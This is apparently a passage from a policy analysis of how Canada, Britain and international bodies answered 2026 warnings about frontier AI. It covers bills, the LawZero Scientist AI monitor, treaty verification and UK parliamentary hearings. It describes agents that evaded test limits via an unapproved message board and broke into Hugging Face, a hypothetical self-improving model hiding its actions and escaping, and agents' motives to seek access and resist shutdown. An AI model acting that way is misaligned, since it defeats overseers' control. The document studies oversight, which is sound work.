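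The timing is also poor. Michael Geist, a Canadian law professor, estimates that the law would not take effect until about 2030. The rules on surveillance pricing are unlikely to apply before 2028, and Solomon has said he wants to be "super careful" with them (Canadian Press, *Canada's new surveillance pricing rules not likely to take effect before 2028*, 2026). It is reasonable to take time over a complicated privacy law, but Coxon had said that people in the industry feared a catastrophe before the end of the decade, which is about when the regulator would begin enforcing the law on Geist's estimate.

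### The AI bill that died in 2025

Canada had previously tried to regulate AI systems more directly. In June 2022 the government introduced Bill C-27, which combined a privacy reform with an Artificial Intelligence and Data Act. The AI act would have required companies to assess and reduce the risks of "high-impact" AI systems, and let a minister order a company to stop using or offering such a system if it posed a serious risk of imminent harm. Critics complained that the bill left too much to later regulations, including which systems counted as high-impact. In 2023 the government proposed amendments that would have added duties for general-purpose models.

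Bill C-27 died without a final vote in January 2025, when Prime Minister Justin Trudeau had Parliament prorogued. The government then revived the privacy reform as Bill C-36, but no equivalent of C-27's AI act appears in accounts of the new bill.

The lost act would not have settled Coxon's concerns either. It mainly covered systems that companies used or sold commercially, so it probably would not have applied to an unreleased model inside a Californian laboratory. It would still have given Canada a legal power it lacked in September 2026, to take an AI system off the Canadian market because of the harm it might do.

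The Canadian Press lists Canada among the countries that turned towards the economic benefits of AI as warnings about extinction faded from the headlines. The introduction to Canada's national AI strategy fits that description. In it, Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada says that more than 3,500 Canadian companies are developing AI, and praises one whose soil maps help farmers use less fertiliser. The department also promises a "responsible, safe, and sovereign" industry.

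### The Canadian AI Safety Institute

The strategy also gave C$50 million to the Canadian AI Safety Institute, the federal body that researches AI risks. The institute had opened in November 2024 with C$50 million over five years, and in Vancouver Solomon called the new money "another $50 million", so it seems to double the original funding. According to the Prime Minister's summary of the strategy, the government wants the institute to be able to carry out "transparent evaluations of AI models". Solomon described its work as model testing, evaluation, model release and incident reporting.

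These are the right subjects for someone worried about loss of control. A good evaluation can show that a model behaves differently when its inputs suggest that nobody is watching, and incident reports can show whether several companies are having the same problem. The institute cannot decide whether a company may release a model, though the phrase "model release" might suggest that it can. It also cannot compel a developer to hand over a model or report an incident. It is part of the federal industry department and supports much of its research through the Canadian Institute for Advanced Research, a funding organisation.

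Some of Canada's safety research also depends on Britain. In 2025, the institute pledged C$1 million to the Alignment Project, a research fund run by AISI, according to BetaKit's *Canada’s AI safety institute pledges $1 million to UK counterpart*. Bengio joined the fund's advisory board the same year. The partnership, which the two countries renewed in October 2026, was therefore not a reaction to Coxon's resignation, although Solomon later cited it as a way to track alignment problems.

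Working with AISI makes sense for a smaller institute, since AISI has more staff and more experience with unreleased models. But like Britain's own testing, the arrangement depends on developers giving AISI their models before release. Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 without doing so, which left Canada with no British pre-launch results to learn from.

### LawZero and Scientist AI

The largest sum in Canada's answer was for LawZero, a non-profit that Bengio founded in June 2025. At the Montreal conference on 16 September, Solomon announced that Canada and Germany would together invest up to $300 million in it. *Yoshua Bengio’s LawZero receives $300 million backing from Canada and Germany* (Riehl, 2026) gives the amount in Canadian dollars, and LawZero (2026) also describes it as a maximum.

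A week later, Solomon said Canada's share was C$150 million, which leaves up to C$150 million for Germany. In November, Jäger reported that the two countries had jointly invested C$150 million, but that was probably Canada's share alone. On these figures, Canada promised one non-profit three times as much as its strategy gave the national safety institute.

The announcement came eight days after Coxon resigned, but the plan predated his resignation. In February, Canada and Germany had signed a declaration that named LawZero's field of research as a possible area for joint work, according to the Government of Canada's *Canada and Germany sign AI joint declaration and launch Sovereign Technology Alliance* (2026). The Logic had also reported before the resignation that Ottawa would back LawZero, though the amount was still unknown. Coxon's posts brought the investment more attention, but there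 is no sign that they caused it.

Besides improving safety, the investment was meant to reduce Canada's dependence on foreign technology. The February declaration had set that goal for both countries, and Solomon said the investment would strengthen "Canada's sovereign AI capacity". *Canada and Germany show what a middle-power AI bet looks like* (Hogg, 2026) discusses the investment in the context of the two countries' alliance. LawZero will use the money to hire researchers, open an office in Berlin and set up computing infrastructure in Canada with the Canadian companies Hypertec and 5C.

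#### How it would differ from an agent

LawZero is developing Scientist AI, which would be able to monitor other AI systems. It is easiest to understand by starting with an ordinary agent, which pursues a goal someone has given it by choosing an action that seems likely to help, looking at the result and choosing again. If more computer access would help, the agent has a reason to seek it. If its operator is about to switch it off before it has finished, it may have a reason to prevent that too. Nobody has to program in either motive, because both follow from pursuing the goal.

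Scientist AI would not choose actions in pursuit of a goal. It would analyse information and give conclusions based on evidence without pursuing any objectives of its own, according to Fortin (2026), in *Canada et Allemagne misent jusqu’à 300 M$ sur l’IA de Yoshua Bengio*. The Logic adds that it would have no memory, which should make it harder for the system to carry a plan from one question to the next. In outline, Bengio's proposal works like this:

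1. The system studies data and forms several possible explanations for it, much as a scientist forms hypotheses.
2. It judges how well each explanation fits the evidence. Where several remain plausible, it keeps them all.
3. When someone asks a question, it combines these explanations into a probability and gives that as its answer. It does not try to bring about any particular result.
4. To guard an agent, it looks at each action the agent proposes and estimates the chance of serious harm. If the chance is above a limit that people have set, the software blocks the action.

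Suppose an agent assigned to speed up a slow program proposes copying itself to another company's server, where it would have more computing power. Scientist AI might estimate a 60% chance that this would cause a serious security breach. If the limit is 1%, the copying is blocked, even if the agent is still trying to get the extra computing power.

The guard's main appeal is that it does not share the agent's motives. If a company uses one agent to watch another, both may have learned the same bad habits in training, or they may cooperate. A system with no goals would have nothing to gain from letting a dangerous action through. According to Jäger, Bengio has gone further and claimed that he can build an AI that is incapable by design of going rogue.

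That claim is much harder to establish. LawZero would have to show that a very capable system has no goals, but researchers cannot yet reliably determine a model's aims from its inner workings. The guard would also have to predict the effects of the agent's actions, which gets harder as agents become more capable. Someone could also misuse a goalless system by repeatedly asking it for the best next step toward some aim and carrying out each answer, which would make the system part of an agent.

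Despite these objections, it is sensible to fund an approach that differs from the large companies' if alignment is unsolved, and Canada can do this without anyone's permission. But LawZero is still developing Scientist AI, so on 9 September it was only a possible technical solution. LawZero has also said that it chose to be a non-profit to protect its work from market and government pressures, and it will now have to maintain that independence with two governments among its main funders.

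Bengio does not think research is enough. Riehl notes that he has signed several open letters about uncontrolled AI development. In one of them, he and Geoffrey Hinton, Canada's two best-known AI researchers, joined a call to ban the development of superintelligence. Solomon cited Bengio repeatedly and praised him in Vancouver as the most cited scientist in the world, but he adopted Bengio's research programme without the ban.

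### What the measures could do about a foreign laboratory

Coxon's central fear was that a company would build AI that improves itself. Suppose a company in California has a model that can do most of its research. The company has the model design a successor, which designs another, and keeps all of them on its own servers. After several rounds, the newest model, which nobody outside the company has used, is better at research than the staff and has learned to hide some of what it does.

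| Measure | Could it detect the danger? | Could it prevent it? | Could it penalise the company? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bill C-36 and the new regulator | No, though an investigation might find misused personal data | No | Only for breaking privacy or online safety rules |
| Canadian AI Safety Institute | Only if the company shared the model or reported an incident | No, though it could advise the company | No |
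| LawZero's Scientist AI | Possibly, if it works and the company installs it | Possibly, on the same conditions | No |
| The proposed technology stability board | Only if it could examine models during development | That depends on powers nobody has yet agreed | No penalty in the proposal as Solomon described it |

Scientist AI comes closest to addressing the danger, because it could work inside the laboratory while the models were improving. But an agent that does AI research constantly writes training code and runs experiments, so Scientist AI might not be able to tell a harmful change to the next model from any other edit. It would also slow the work down whenever it blocked something by mistake. A company in a race might decide to do without it, and no Canadian law could make the company install it.

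Solomon said in September that the proposed board would evaluate models before release, but in this example the company never releases its models. An agreement would have to cover models that companies use internally, and the United States would have to take part because the laboratory is there. By November Solomon was describing the board as a "cooperative mechanism" for countries to work together on testing, evaluation, incident reporting and release. Governments would accept this more easily than a body that inspects laboratories, but it would give Canada less protection against a company that refused to cooperate.

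Canada would have somewhat more options if the system escaped. If it broke into a Canadian company's computers and copied customer records, the federal cyber security centre could help the company contain the attack, and an incident report to the Canadian AI Safety Institute could warn others. Privacy law might also apply, but investigators would probably first examine whether the company had protected its customers' records properly. The laboratory that built the system could be harder to penalise, especially if it had no customers or offices in Canada.

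## Calls for an international agreement, and how other governments answered

Britain and Canada could not order an American company to stop training a model. A treaty could restrain one, but only if the United States joined it and enforced it at home. Darren Jones, a former British minister, proposed a treaty on 9 September, the day after Coxon resigned. Within two weeks, leaders from 20 countries had asked for something weaker, and President Donald Trump had told the United Nations that he rejected international control of AI.

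### Darren Jones's letter

Jones wrote to Burnham, to the UN secretary-general, António Guterres, and to Mathias Cormann, head of the OECD, a group of mostly wealthy countries that draws up shared policy standards. He asked for a "new multi-national treaty for the regulated and safe development of superintelligence" and wanted the subject on the agenda of the coming G7 and G20 meetings. He did not want a ban on innovation or scientific work.

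The letter was a direct response to the exchange at Anthropic. In it, Jones cited Hubinger's comments, according to a Sky News report carried by Gaydio. He noted the argument over whether the warnings concerned the end of humanity or were "marketing hype" before a share listing, and concluded that "either way, governments must now step in." That conclusion is too sweeping, because the case for a treaty on superintelligence would be much weaker if the warnings were only marketing, though the agents that escaped over the summer would still give governments a reason to share incident reports. But Jones was right that governments could not wait for the argument to end, since nobody can settle it before the systems exist.

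Jones, a former minister who had been chief secretary to the prime minister under Keir Starmer, did not speak for Burnham's government. Press reports of the letter quote no reply from Burnham, Guterres or Cormann. The Cabinet Office's statement that day, which AJ Bell printed below Jones's words, did not mention a treaty.

The British government came closer to answering on 28 September. Lord Goldsmith, a Conservative peer, had asked what discussions ministers were having with other governments about regulating superintelligent AI internationally. In a written answer on UK Parliament's website, Lord Wood replied for the Foreign Office that Britain regulated most AI at the point of use, that AISI shared information with its foreign counterparts, and that Britain chaired an international network on measuring and evaluating advanced AI. The network's members include the United States, the EU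 and France. Wood did not mention any talks about a treaty or other binding rules.

### What the companies' leaders asked for

Some of the people building frontier models had asked for international action before Jones did. City AM reports that Amodei and Anthropic co-founder Jared Kaplan were among more than 1,000 AI workers who had backed an international effort to develop ways of slowing frontier AI. This was probably the open letter of July. Its signatories wanted governments to be able to slow development, which is a smaller request than asking for a slowdown. The ability has to come first, because a government that agreed to a slowdown today would have no tested way to check that companies abroad were complying.

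Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, published his own warning a few days before Coxon resigned. He was worried that no one was prepared for "a continued rapid rise in machine intelligence" and thought that technical work had to be accompanied by "broader interventions", which could mean anything from stricter testing to a treaty.

Amodei was more specific in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, an essay he published on 12 September. He asked companies to improve their models more slowly and to give independent evaluators complete access to their laboratories, according to Roytburg (2026), in *Trump calls AI oversight a 'globalist scheme'*. He also wanted companies to coordinate and governments to cooperate. Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk of xAI publicly supported him. Jensen Huang, the chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, called the fears overblown.

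This was close to the agreement between laboratories that Coxon had hoped for, but so far the companies had only said they were willing. A company that slows down alone falls behind, and none of them can easily tell whether the others have slowed down too. An agreement among competitors to hold back their products might also break competition law. Governments could check that each company had slowed down and give the agreement legal permission, and the American government mattered most for these companies.

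### Volker Türk's speech and letter

Volker Türk, the UN human rights chief, called for international rules on AI the day before Coxon's posts, so the posts cannot have prompted his speech. He told the UN Human Rights Council on 7 September that a handful of men held almost unlimited power over AI, and he called for agreed red lines (Stanciuc, 2026, *UN rights chief calls for international red lines on AI*). He also warned of an "existential threat to humanity" (BNN Bloomberg, 2026, *AI could pose ‘existential risk to humanity’*).

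Türk's open letter of 14 September is more clearly connected to the week's events. He welcomed Amodei's proposal but called voluntary self-regulation "nowhere near sufficient". He wanted the countries that host frontier companies to verify what the companies' models can do, and to require the companies to report serious incidents and examine their effects on human rights. He said the United States and China in particular should align their approaches so that competition between them did not lead to a "race to the bottom". The UN's news service, in an article republished by Global Issues as *Countries must increase AI regulation to avoid ‘existential risks’* (2026), described the letter as coming six days after Coxon's resignation.

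According to The New Indian Express' *UN calls for 'urgent action' to rein in AI* (2026), Türk sent the letter to AI developers as well as countries and complained that the world was "almost entirely reliant" on a few companies to make the right choices. As UN human rights chief, he can investigate, report and embarrass, but only member states can pass laws or negotiate a treaty.

### The leaders' call of 21 September

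A week later, national leaders made a joint appeal organised by Alexander Stubb, the president of Finland, and Jonas Gahr Støre, the prime minister of Norway. It appeared on the Finnish president's website as *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026). The other signatories included the German chancellor, Friedrich Merz, whose government had agreed the week before to fund LawZero with Canada. Anthony Albanese of Australia, Mark Carney of Canada, Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, and the leaders of Kenya, Singapore and South Africa also signed.

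News reports differ on how many countries took part. The President of the Republic of Finland's *Presidentti Stubb ja Norjan pääministeri* (2026) gives 22 leaders from 20 countries. The list of names matches those figures, since Finland has two signatories and von der Leyen represents the Commission.

The signatories made three requests:

1. Companies should develop transparent safety protocols, including "mandatory pre-deployment testing" and evaluation by qualified outsiders with enough access to assess the risks.
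2. Governments and regional organisations should coordinate their standards, share reports of serious incidents, and make sure that countries in every region can get trusted evaluations.
3. UN members should build on existing arrangements and "explore creating" an international institution that could set standards, enable verification, and bring states together when AI capabilities cross agreed thresholds.

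The New Indian Express' *Trump renames artificial intelligence as 'super intelligence', rejects international regulation of AI* (2026) somewhat overstates this by describing it as a demand for binding safety measures. The leaders directed their request for mandatory testing at companies and did not promise laws requiring it. They asked only for the new institution to be explored, and they did not ask anyone to pause training or forbid superintelligence. Still, Merz, Carney and von der Leyen had now endorsed the idea that outsiders should examine frontier models before release and that somebody should be able to verify the results, which was more definite than anything Solomon had said in Edmonton twelve days earlier.

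The signatories did not name Coxon or Anthropic. They first mentioned AI systems that had bypassed testing safeguards and got into real computers, then wrote that "leading scientists and executives" were warning about the pace of development. Amodei fits that description better than Coxon, who was neither an executive nor a well-known scientist. Euronews' *Leaders push for AI safeguards as Trump touts 'Super Intelligence'* (2026) likewise attributed AI's prominence at the UN that week to both the incidents and the warnings from company insiders. Getting 22 leaders to agree on a text also takes time, so Stubb and Støre may have started before 8 September. Coxon probably helped to make the subject urgent, but the leaders could have written the same text without him.

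*Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the United States, China, Britain, France, Japan and India had not signed the statement by 22 September. Two of those countries host the leading laboratories. Britain has the best-known testing institute, and Burnham's government was under pressure to join, according to *Burnham urged to back international call for tougher AI rules* (Wingate, 2026). The organisers left the statement open for more leaders to sign.

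### Burnham's promise for the G20

Burnham preferred a process that Britain would run. On the eve of the General Assembly, apparently on 21 September, he told reporters in New York that Britain would use its 2027 G20 presidency to try to broker a worldwide agreement on AI. According to *Andy Burnham seeks global AI deal via UK G20 presidency* (Stanciuc, 2026), he thought Britain's relations with the EU, the United States and China, and AISI's expertise, would let it act as an "honest broker".

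Burnham also said that warnings from people who knew the technology had made him think again, though he did not want to become a "doom-monger". He did not say whose warnings he meant, but this was a clearer response to them than anything he said at Prime Minister's Questions on 9 September. It also partly met Jones's request, since Jones had wanted AI on the G20's agenda. Burnham promised to seek an agreement, but did not say that it would be a treaty or cover superintelligence.

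Burnham could probably have signed the Finnish list without much damage. It included Canada, Germany and Australia, which also have good relations with Washington, and the signatories had asked for little that AISI was not already doing. Staying off the list was arguably better if he wanted to mediate, because a broker who has already signed one side's demands may find it harder to bring in the others, and he was about to have his first meeting with Trump as prime minister. Burnham was still seeking a deal for 2027 when he spoke to MPs on 30 November, according to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026). By then his ministers had named the plan the Manchester Compact.

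### Guterres, the Security Council and France

Addressing world leaders on 22 September, Guterres called for the "responsible pacing" of AI, a phrase close to Amodei's, and said that AI agents were "going rogue". Xinhua's *Trump rejects calls for int'l regulation on AI* (2026) reports that he said the countries leading in AI should share information about new safety risks, and governments should create a multilateral framework for managing them. He wanted this framework to have independent oversight. *뉴욕 유엔 총회 첫날...AI 논의가 핵보다 뜨거웠다* (정, 2026) reports that he compared the task to the Cold War, when rival powers accepted that they had to manage a shared threat to their existence.

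The UN already had the beginnings of such a framework. In 2025 the General Assembly created a scientific panel to assess AI's risks and a Global Dialogue on AI Governance, where countries discuss rules. The Dialogue first met in Geneva in July 2026. On 21 September the panel warned that current safeguards were "unravelling", citing the attack on Hugging Face. The panel can report its findings to governments but has no power to inspect laboratories.

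On 23 September Amodei, Altman and Clément Delangue, the chief executive of Hugging Face, briefed the UN Security Council. *Statement* (Aguirre, 2026) reports that they called for international cooperation, common standards for testing models and better disclosure of incidents. France had organised the session to discuss malicious use of AI and loss of control. The Chinese developers DeepSeek and Moonshot had been invited, but Roytburg could not find out beforehand whether they would attend.

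The French president, Emmanuel Macron, had spoken mainly about dependence in his own speech the day before. He said that nobody wanted to be a vassal of the great powers and proposed that countries pool money and computing power to build an advanced open-source model, which 정 describes as a "third way" between the United States and China. Such a model would help countries that feared another cut-off like the one in June. It would also add another frontier developer to the race, and anyone who downloaded an open model could remove its safeguards. Macron's two concerns therefore conflict unless the shared model comes with strict testing.

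France hosted a further round of talks in November. On 9 November it joined Bahrain, Canada, Finland, the Netherlands and Norway in a declaration with ten companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft and the French developer Mistral. The *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (Prime Minister of Canada, 2026) explicitly builds on the September call and the Security Council session. The signatories committed to a common framework for evaluating frontier models and managing their risks, including loss of control. They also agreed to publish the non-sensitive findings from their evaluations in a standard format so that people could compare them.

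The Paris declaration is more practical than the September call and has the advantage that two leading American laboratories, Anthropic and OpenAI, signed it. Google, Meta and xAI did not, and neither did the American, British, Chinese or German governments. Its most demanding sentence commits the signatories to "strict compliance" with safety standards that competent national authorities have set or recognised. For an American laboratory, the obvious authority is a federal one. If federal standards are weak or don't exist, Anthropic and OpenAI could meet this commitment without changing anything.

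### The American position

Trump spoke to the General Assembly on the same day as Guterres. He said the United States "totally rejects" any attempt to build a "globalist scheme" to control AI, and that he would not stifle something that would be "bigger than the industrial revolution". He compared people who warn that AI could kill everyone to those who had warned about global warming. He said the Department of Justice would be watching if AI caused trouble.

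Trump had also singled out Amodei by name in a post after the essay on pacing appeared. He called the existential threat a "hoax" and wrote that the only safeguard AI needed was a president with a "high IQ". Roytburg notes that he also stressed his administration's criminal and regulatory power over AI companies. The administration had used that power against Anthropic in June.

So Trump objects to sharing power over AI companies with other governments, and to using it because of a danger he says is not real, but he does not object to the power itself. Burnham pointed out before their meeting that Trump had acknowledged some of AI's risks, and Trump did tell the General Assembly that every major technology "brings challenges". A negotiator might get further with him on cyber attacks than on extinction. Congress was also less united than Trump's speech suggested. Euronews' *'A gamble with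 our lives'* (2026) mentions a new push there to ban superintelligent AI.

On 29 September, a week after the speech, Trump and AI companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments. On 3 December the White House said Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the year, as Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (December 2026). Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due by 31 January 2027.

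The Accord's name is misleading, because Trump has decided that the American government should call all AI "super intelligence". In an executive order the same day, he told federal agencies to use the term, as the law firm Arnold & Porter explains in *What's In A Name?* (November 2026). The legal definition of AI stayed the same. So the Accord is not about superintelligence in the sense that Coxon, Hubinger and Jones use the word.

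Outside auditors could still be useful, because they might find that a laboratory's monitoring is poor, and the company that hired them would have trouble ignoring the result without embarrassment. But they cannot stop a training run, and the commitments, which are between American companies and their own president, give other governments no right to see what the auditors find. The Accord provides some of the testing that foreign governments asked for in September, but does not involve them in it.

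### What a treaty would restrict

Jones wanted a treaty on "safe development", which sounds milder than the prohibition many campaigners want. In June, Andrea Miotti, who runs the campaign group ControlAI, had argued for a ban in *We Need an International Treaty to Ban Superintelligence* (2026). The two proposals might have the same effect for some years. A treaty might let a company build a superintelligence only after showing that people could control it. Hubinger says Anthropic has no plan yet for aligning one, so no company could meet that condition, and the treaty would work as a ban until the science improved. If the treaty accepted weaker evidence, such as good results on today's tests, it might permit the gamble Coxon complained about.

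The British government has turned down the MP Alex Sobel's bill to ban superintelligence, which rules out the stricter version for now, according to *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no* (Stan, 2026).

Negotiators would also need a definition that inspectors could apply before anyone had built a superintelligence, when its abilities could not yet be tested. A treaty could, for example, limit the amount of computing used in training. The EU's AI Act already uses this measure, presuming that a general-purpose model carries systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetical operations. A company can calculate that figure in advance. But developers keep finding ways to get the same ability out of less computing, so a fixed limit would allow more capable models every year.

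A limit on recursive self-improvement would address Hubinger's fear more directly, but it would be much harder to draft. Claude already writes most of the new code at Anthropic, so lawyers would have to decide how much of the work a model may do before it counts as designing its successor. Signatories of the September call suggested that states meet when capabilities cross agreed thresholds, which would partly solve this problem. Governments could start with rough limits and revise them, as long as they could meet quickly enough to keep up with improvements in the models.

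### Checking that everyone complies

Supporters of a treaty accept that it could not rely on trust alone. ControlAI has urged Canada to negotiate a "trust but verify" regime. In September 2025 more than 200 political leaders, Nobel laureates and others asked for "clear and verifiable red lines" by the end of 2026, according to Semafor's *World leaders demand consensus on AI safety in open letter* (2025). A few weeks before that deadline, governments had issued declarations but had not reached such an agreement.

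Some of the verification looks feasible. A country would struggle to hide a large data centre, because it uses a great deal of electricity and tens of thousands of specialised chips that only a few manufacturers can make. Finding out what the chips are doing is harder, because the same machines can train a new model, run experiments or answer customers' questions.

Suppose a treaty set its limit at the European figure of 10²⁵ operations, and a company had 100,000 chips, each performing 400 trillion useful operations a second, a realistic rate for the leading chips of 2023. Together the chips would perform 4 × 10¹⁹ operations a second and reach the limit in 250,000 seconds, or just under three days. An inspector who visited once a month could miss the entire training run. Monitoring would have to be continuous, using devices on the chips or records that the company could not falsify. The company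 would worry that foreign inspectors might steal its methods.

Transformer's *Why we need a moratorium on superintelligence research* gives the usual reply, that hostile countries have reached difficult agreements before. It cites a nuclear treaty of the 1980s and the Chemical Weapons Convention, which 98% of the world's countries have ratified. The first is presumably the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles, under which American and Soviet inspectors visited each other's bases. That treaty is good evidence that rivals will accept intrusive inspection when frightened enough, but weaker evidence that inspection would work for AI, because inspectors can count missiles, while anyone with access to a model can copy it to another data centre. The United States left the treaty in 2019, after accusing Russia of breaking it.

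AISI's recent experience is also discouraging. Britain is a close American ally with skilled testers and a cooperative relationship with Anthropic, but it did not receive Mythos 5.1 before release. A Chinese inspector in California, or an American one in Hangzhou, would be asking for far more than early access to a model.

### Enforcing the rules

Anthony Aguirre, head of the Future of Life Institute, a campaign group, welcomed the September speeches but thought they were too vague. He wanted every country to license AI companies both before they develop a system and before they release it, to make executives criminally liable for significant harm, and to halt work on recursive self-improvement. He also argued that countries should exclude from their markets any company that failed to meet basic safety requirements.

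The demand that matters most for governments outside the United States is exclusion, because they can bar a company's products without American consent. If the EU, Australia, Canada and the other signatories of the September call all barred the products of a company that refused inspection, that company would lose a great deal of revenue. It would probably agree to inspection if it still expected to make its money by selling products. A company that believed it was months away from superintelligence might decide that foreign sales no longer mattered.

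The countries' own businesses would also lose access to some of the best models, as they did for more than two weeks in June, while American and Chinese competitors kept theirs. Each member would be tempted to leave enforcement to the others. The EU is better placed than most to resist that temptation because it already sets conditions for AI products across a very large market.

Enforcement also has to be stricter for superintelligence than for most weapons. Syria joined the Chemical Weapons Convention in 2013, and international investigators later found that its forces had gone on using chemical weapons. The convention survived and still makes such attacks rarer than they would otherwise be. If Hubinger is right about the danger, a single successful violation of a superintelligence treaty could make it too late for sanctions, so the treaty's members would have to catch violations while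 they were still in progress.

### Bringing in the United States and China

Supporters argue that joining an agreement is in states' own interest. Des Browne, a former British defence secretary, argues that no state gains from a technology that nobody can control and that would strip every state of its sovereignty. Browne (2026) concludes that all governments should therefore be able to agree in principle to prohibit it.

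This is right if governments believe that superintelligence would be uncontrollable. But many may believe that it would probably obey whoever built it, in which case coming second looks worse than taking the risk. A president might accept Hubinger's figure of 10% and still expect China to continue whatever America does. If America stopped alone, most of the danger would remain and China would take the lead. Stopping together would remove most of the danger, but only if each side could see that the other had stopped, so for a leader who already accepts the risk, verification matters more than persuasion.

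Some people in the industry describe their own position this way. In January a peer told the House of Lords that Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, had said he would advocate a pause if other companies and countries did the same, according to Parallel Parliament's *Thursday 29th January 2026* (2026). Such promises require little until the condition is met, but they suggest that a credible agreement would have more support inside the laboratories than the competition between them implies.

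Neither better inspection nor Browne's argument would persuade Trump, because he thinks the danger is a hoax. Supporters of an agreement would have to wait for a different president, or for an incident serious enough to change his mind. China's absence from the September call is harder to interpret, since a government can decline to sign a statement drafted by others and still be willing to negotiate. Roytburg reported that Trump and the Chinese president, Xi Jinping, were due to meet in New York later that month and expected to discuss AI. An understanding between the two would do more to limit the race than a treaty among all other governments.

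The countries that signed in September could still set up their institution, agree on tests and thresholds, and let the United States and China join later. That seems a sensible use of the time, but it is slow. The Chemical Weapons Convention took over a decade to negotiate and more than four years to enter into force after it opened for signature in January 1993.

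## Parliament's inquiries and what British law can require of AI companies

The treaty Darren Jones wanted would need American consent and probably years of negotiation. Parliament can change British law without either. Two select committees were already pressing the government for answers about AI before Coxon resigned, and by November one of them had concluded that Britain had no legislative framework for frontier AI safety.

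### Letters before and after the resignation

On 4 September Chi Onwurah, who chairs the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee, wrote to Narayan about the OpenAI agents that had broken into Hugging Face in July. In the letter, which the House of Commons published, she noted that the agents had got past their test limits by communicating through an unapproved message board. She asked what companies had to report after such an incident and how confident the government was in the companies' testing before release. She also asked whether voluntary commitments were still enough or whether ministers were considering statutory requirements.

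Onwurah also objected that Matt Clifford, a former AI adviser to the prime minister, had taken a global lobbying role with Anthropic and intended to keep chairing ARIA, a public agency that funds ambitious research, much of it involving AI. She called this a clear conflict of interest. Clifford's two roles are also relevant to her question about voluntary commitments, because a system without legal powers depends on good relations between officials and companies. She wanted a reply by 18 September.

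Liam Byrne complained in a letter of 7 September, *Business and Trade Committee meeting* (Byrne, 2026), that his committee had asked in July for time with AISI and had heard nothing firm until that week. AISI had then offered a date during the party conference recess, when MPs would be away. The committee wanted the meeting for its inquiry into AI, business and the future of the workforce, which had little to do with extinction.

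A week after Coxon resigned, Byrne wrote to AISI again, calling its director, Henry de Zoete, to give evidence on 13 October. This time he cited Coxon's resignation, along with warnings from Amodei and Altman, as a sign that public concern had "multiplied". He had also invited Coxon to appear, according to *Former Anthropic researcher behind 'AI could kill us' warning* (Koopman, 2026). This is the clearest case of a British public body acting on the resignation itself. Asked what the authorities could do if a company ignored safety warnings and released a dangerous model, Byrne replied: "We don't think the UK has safeguards to stop that peril."

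Byrne also wrote to Narayan on 16 September, apparently believing that the minister had just sent Cabinet colleagues a letter about AI regulation. Narayan (2026) replied a week later that he had sent no such letter but had published an article in the Times, which he enclosed. He added that the government was keeping "the full range of potential interventions under consideration", but did not commit to any of them.

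### The hearing of 13 October

On 22 September the committee, by then called the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, published letters inviting OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta to appear before it. City AM incorrectly called the letters a summons. A select committee can order a witness in Britain to attend if an invitation fails, but all four companies sent someone.

The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee gave notice of its main questions in *Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic invited to appear before Business Committee* (2026). It planned to ask whether companies should decide for themselves if a model is powerful enough to need independent testing, or whether the law should require it. It also wanted to know whether companies would accept compulsory reporting of serious incidents, including a model behaving deceptively, a model copying itself without authorisation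 and signs that human control was failing. Koopman (2026) reported in *OpenAI and Anthropic summoned to parliament as AI fears grow* that MPs also planned to ask what would make a company halt development and whether regulators should be able to block a release.

The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *AI adoption, safety and governance* (2026) lists three panels of witnesses that afternoon, starting an hour apart. The first panel was Daniel Kokotajlo and Steven Adler, both formerly of OpenAI, and the researchers Aengus Lynch and Geoffrey Irving. Coxon was not listed. On the second panel, Lord Booth-Smith appeared for Anthropic, Tom Duff Gordon for OpenAI, Owen Larter for Google DeepMind and Rob Sherman for Meta. At least three of those four worked on policy, not research. Byrne had written to Koray Kavukcuoglu, who runs Google DeepMind's research, but Larter, a senior director,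 appeared instead. De Zoete was on the last panel with two senior civil servants.

Kokotajlo told MPs that the industry's tolerance of risk was "catastrophically high". He had resigned from OpenAI in 2024 because he no longer believed it would behave responsibly in creating superintelligence. He said he had felt pressure "to mince my words a bit" in public and that the company had stopped some internal research and forecasts from being published. Adler described resistance inside OpenAI to calling its technology dangerous. Koopman (2026) also reports in *AI firms taking 'catastrophically high' risks, ex-OpenAI researcher warns MPs* that Adler admitted the culture may have changed since he left in late 2024.

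This supports Coxon's claim that people in the industry tone down what they say in public. But the evidence is about OpenAI two years earlier, and both men had been making similar criticisms for some time.

Byrne summed up the rest of the afternoon the next day in the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *House of Commons Committee opens major new inquiry into AI security risks* (2026), saying he had heard "disarray among the tech giants over the rules needed to keep us safe". Byrne wanted legislation and so had reason to stress the companies' disagreements, but his description is believable. Anthropic had said in June that a government should be able to block unsafe releases through a transparent legal process, but Meta had refused in 2025 to sign the EU's voluntary code for general-purpose models, which the other three companies accepted.

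Byrne said officials had admitted in their evidence that the government "has still not decided how or when it will act". This was more than three months after MPs and peers began asking about the summer's incidents and the American cut-off, and three weeks after Narayan's letter about the full range of interventions. The committee, which had been finishing a study of AI and jobs in early September, responded by opening a long-term inquiry into AI safety and governance with no closing date.

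### What ministers and AISI can do under existing law

AISI cannot require companies to give it access to their models. The committee said in November that AISI "is not a regulator" and that voluntary cooperation does not guarantee that it will see new models before release, hear about incidents, or get its way when its assessment differs from the company's. A minister told MPs, in an exchange reported by Westminster Brief, that AISI was one of the only laboratories in the world to have engaged with all the frontier companies before they deployed models. That achievement depended on the companies' consent, as Anthropic showed when it withheld Mythos 5.1.

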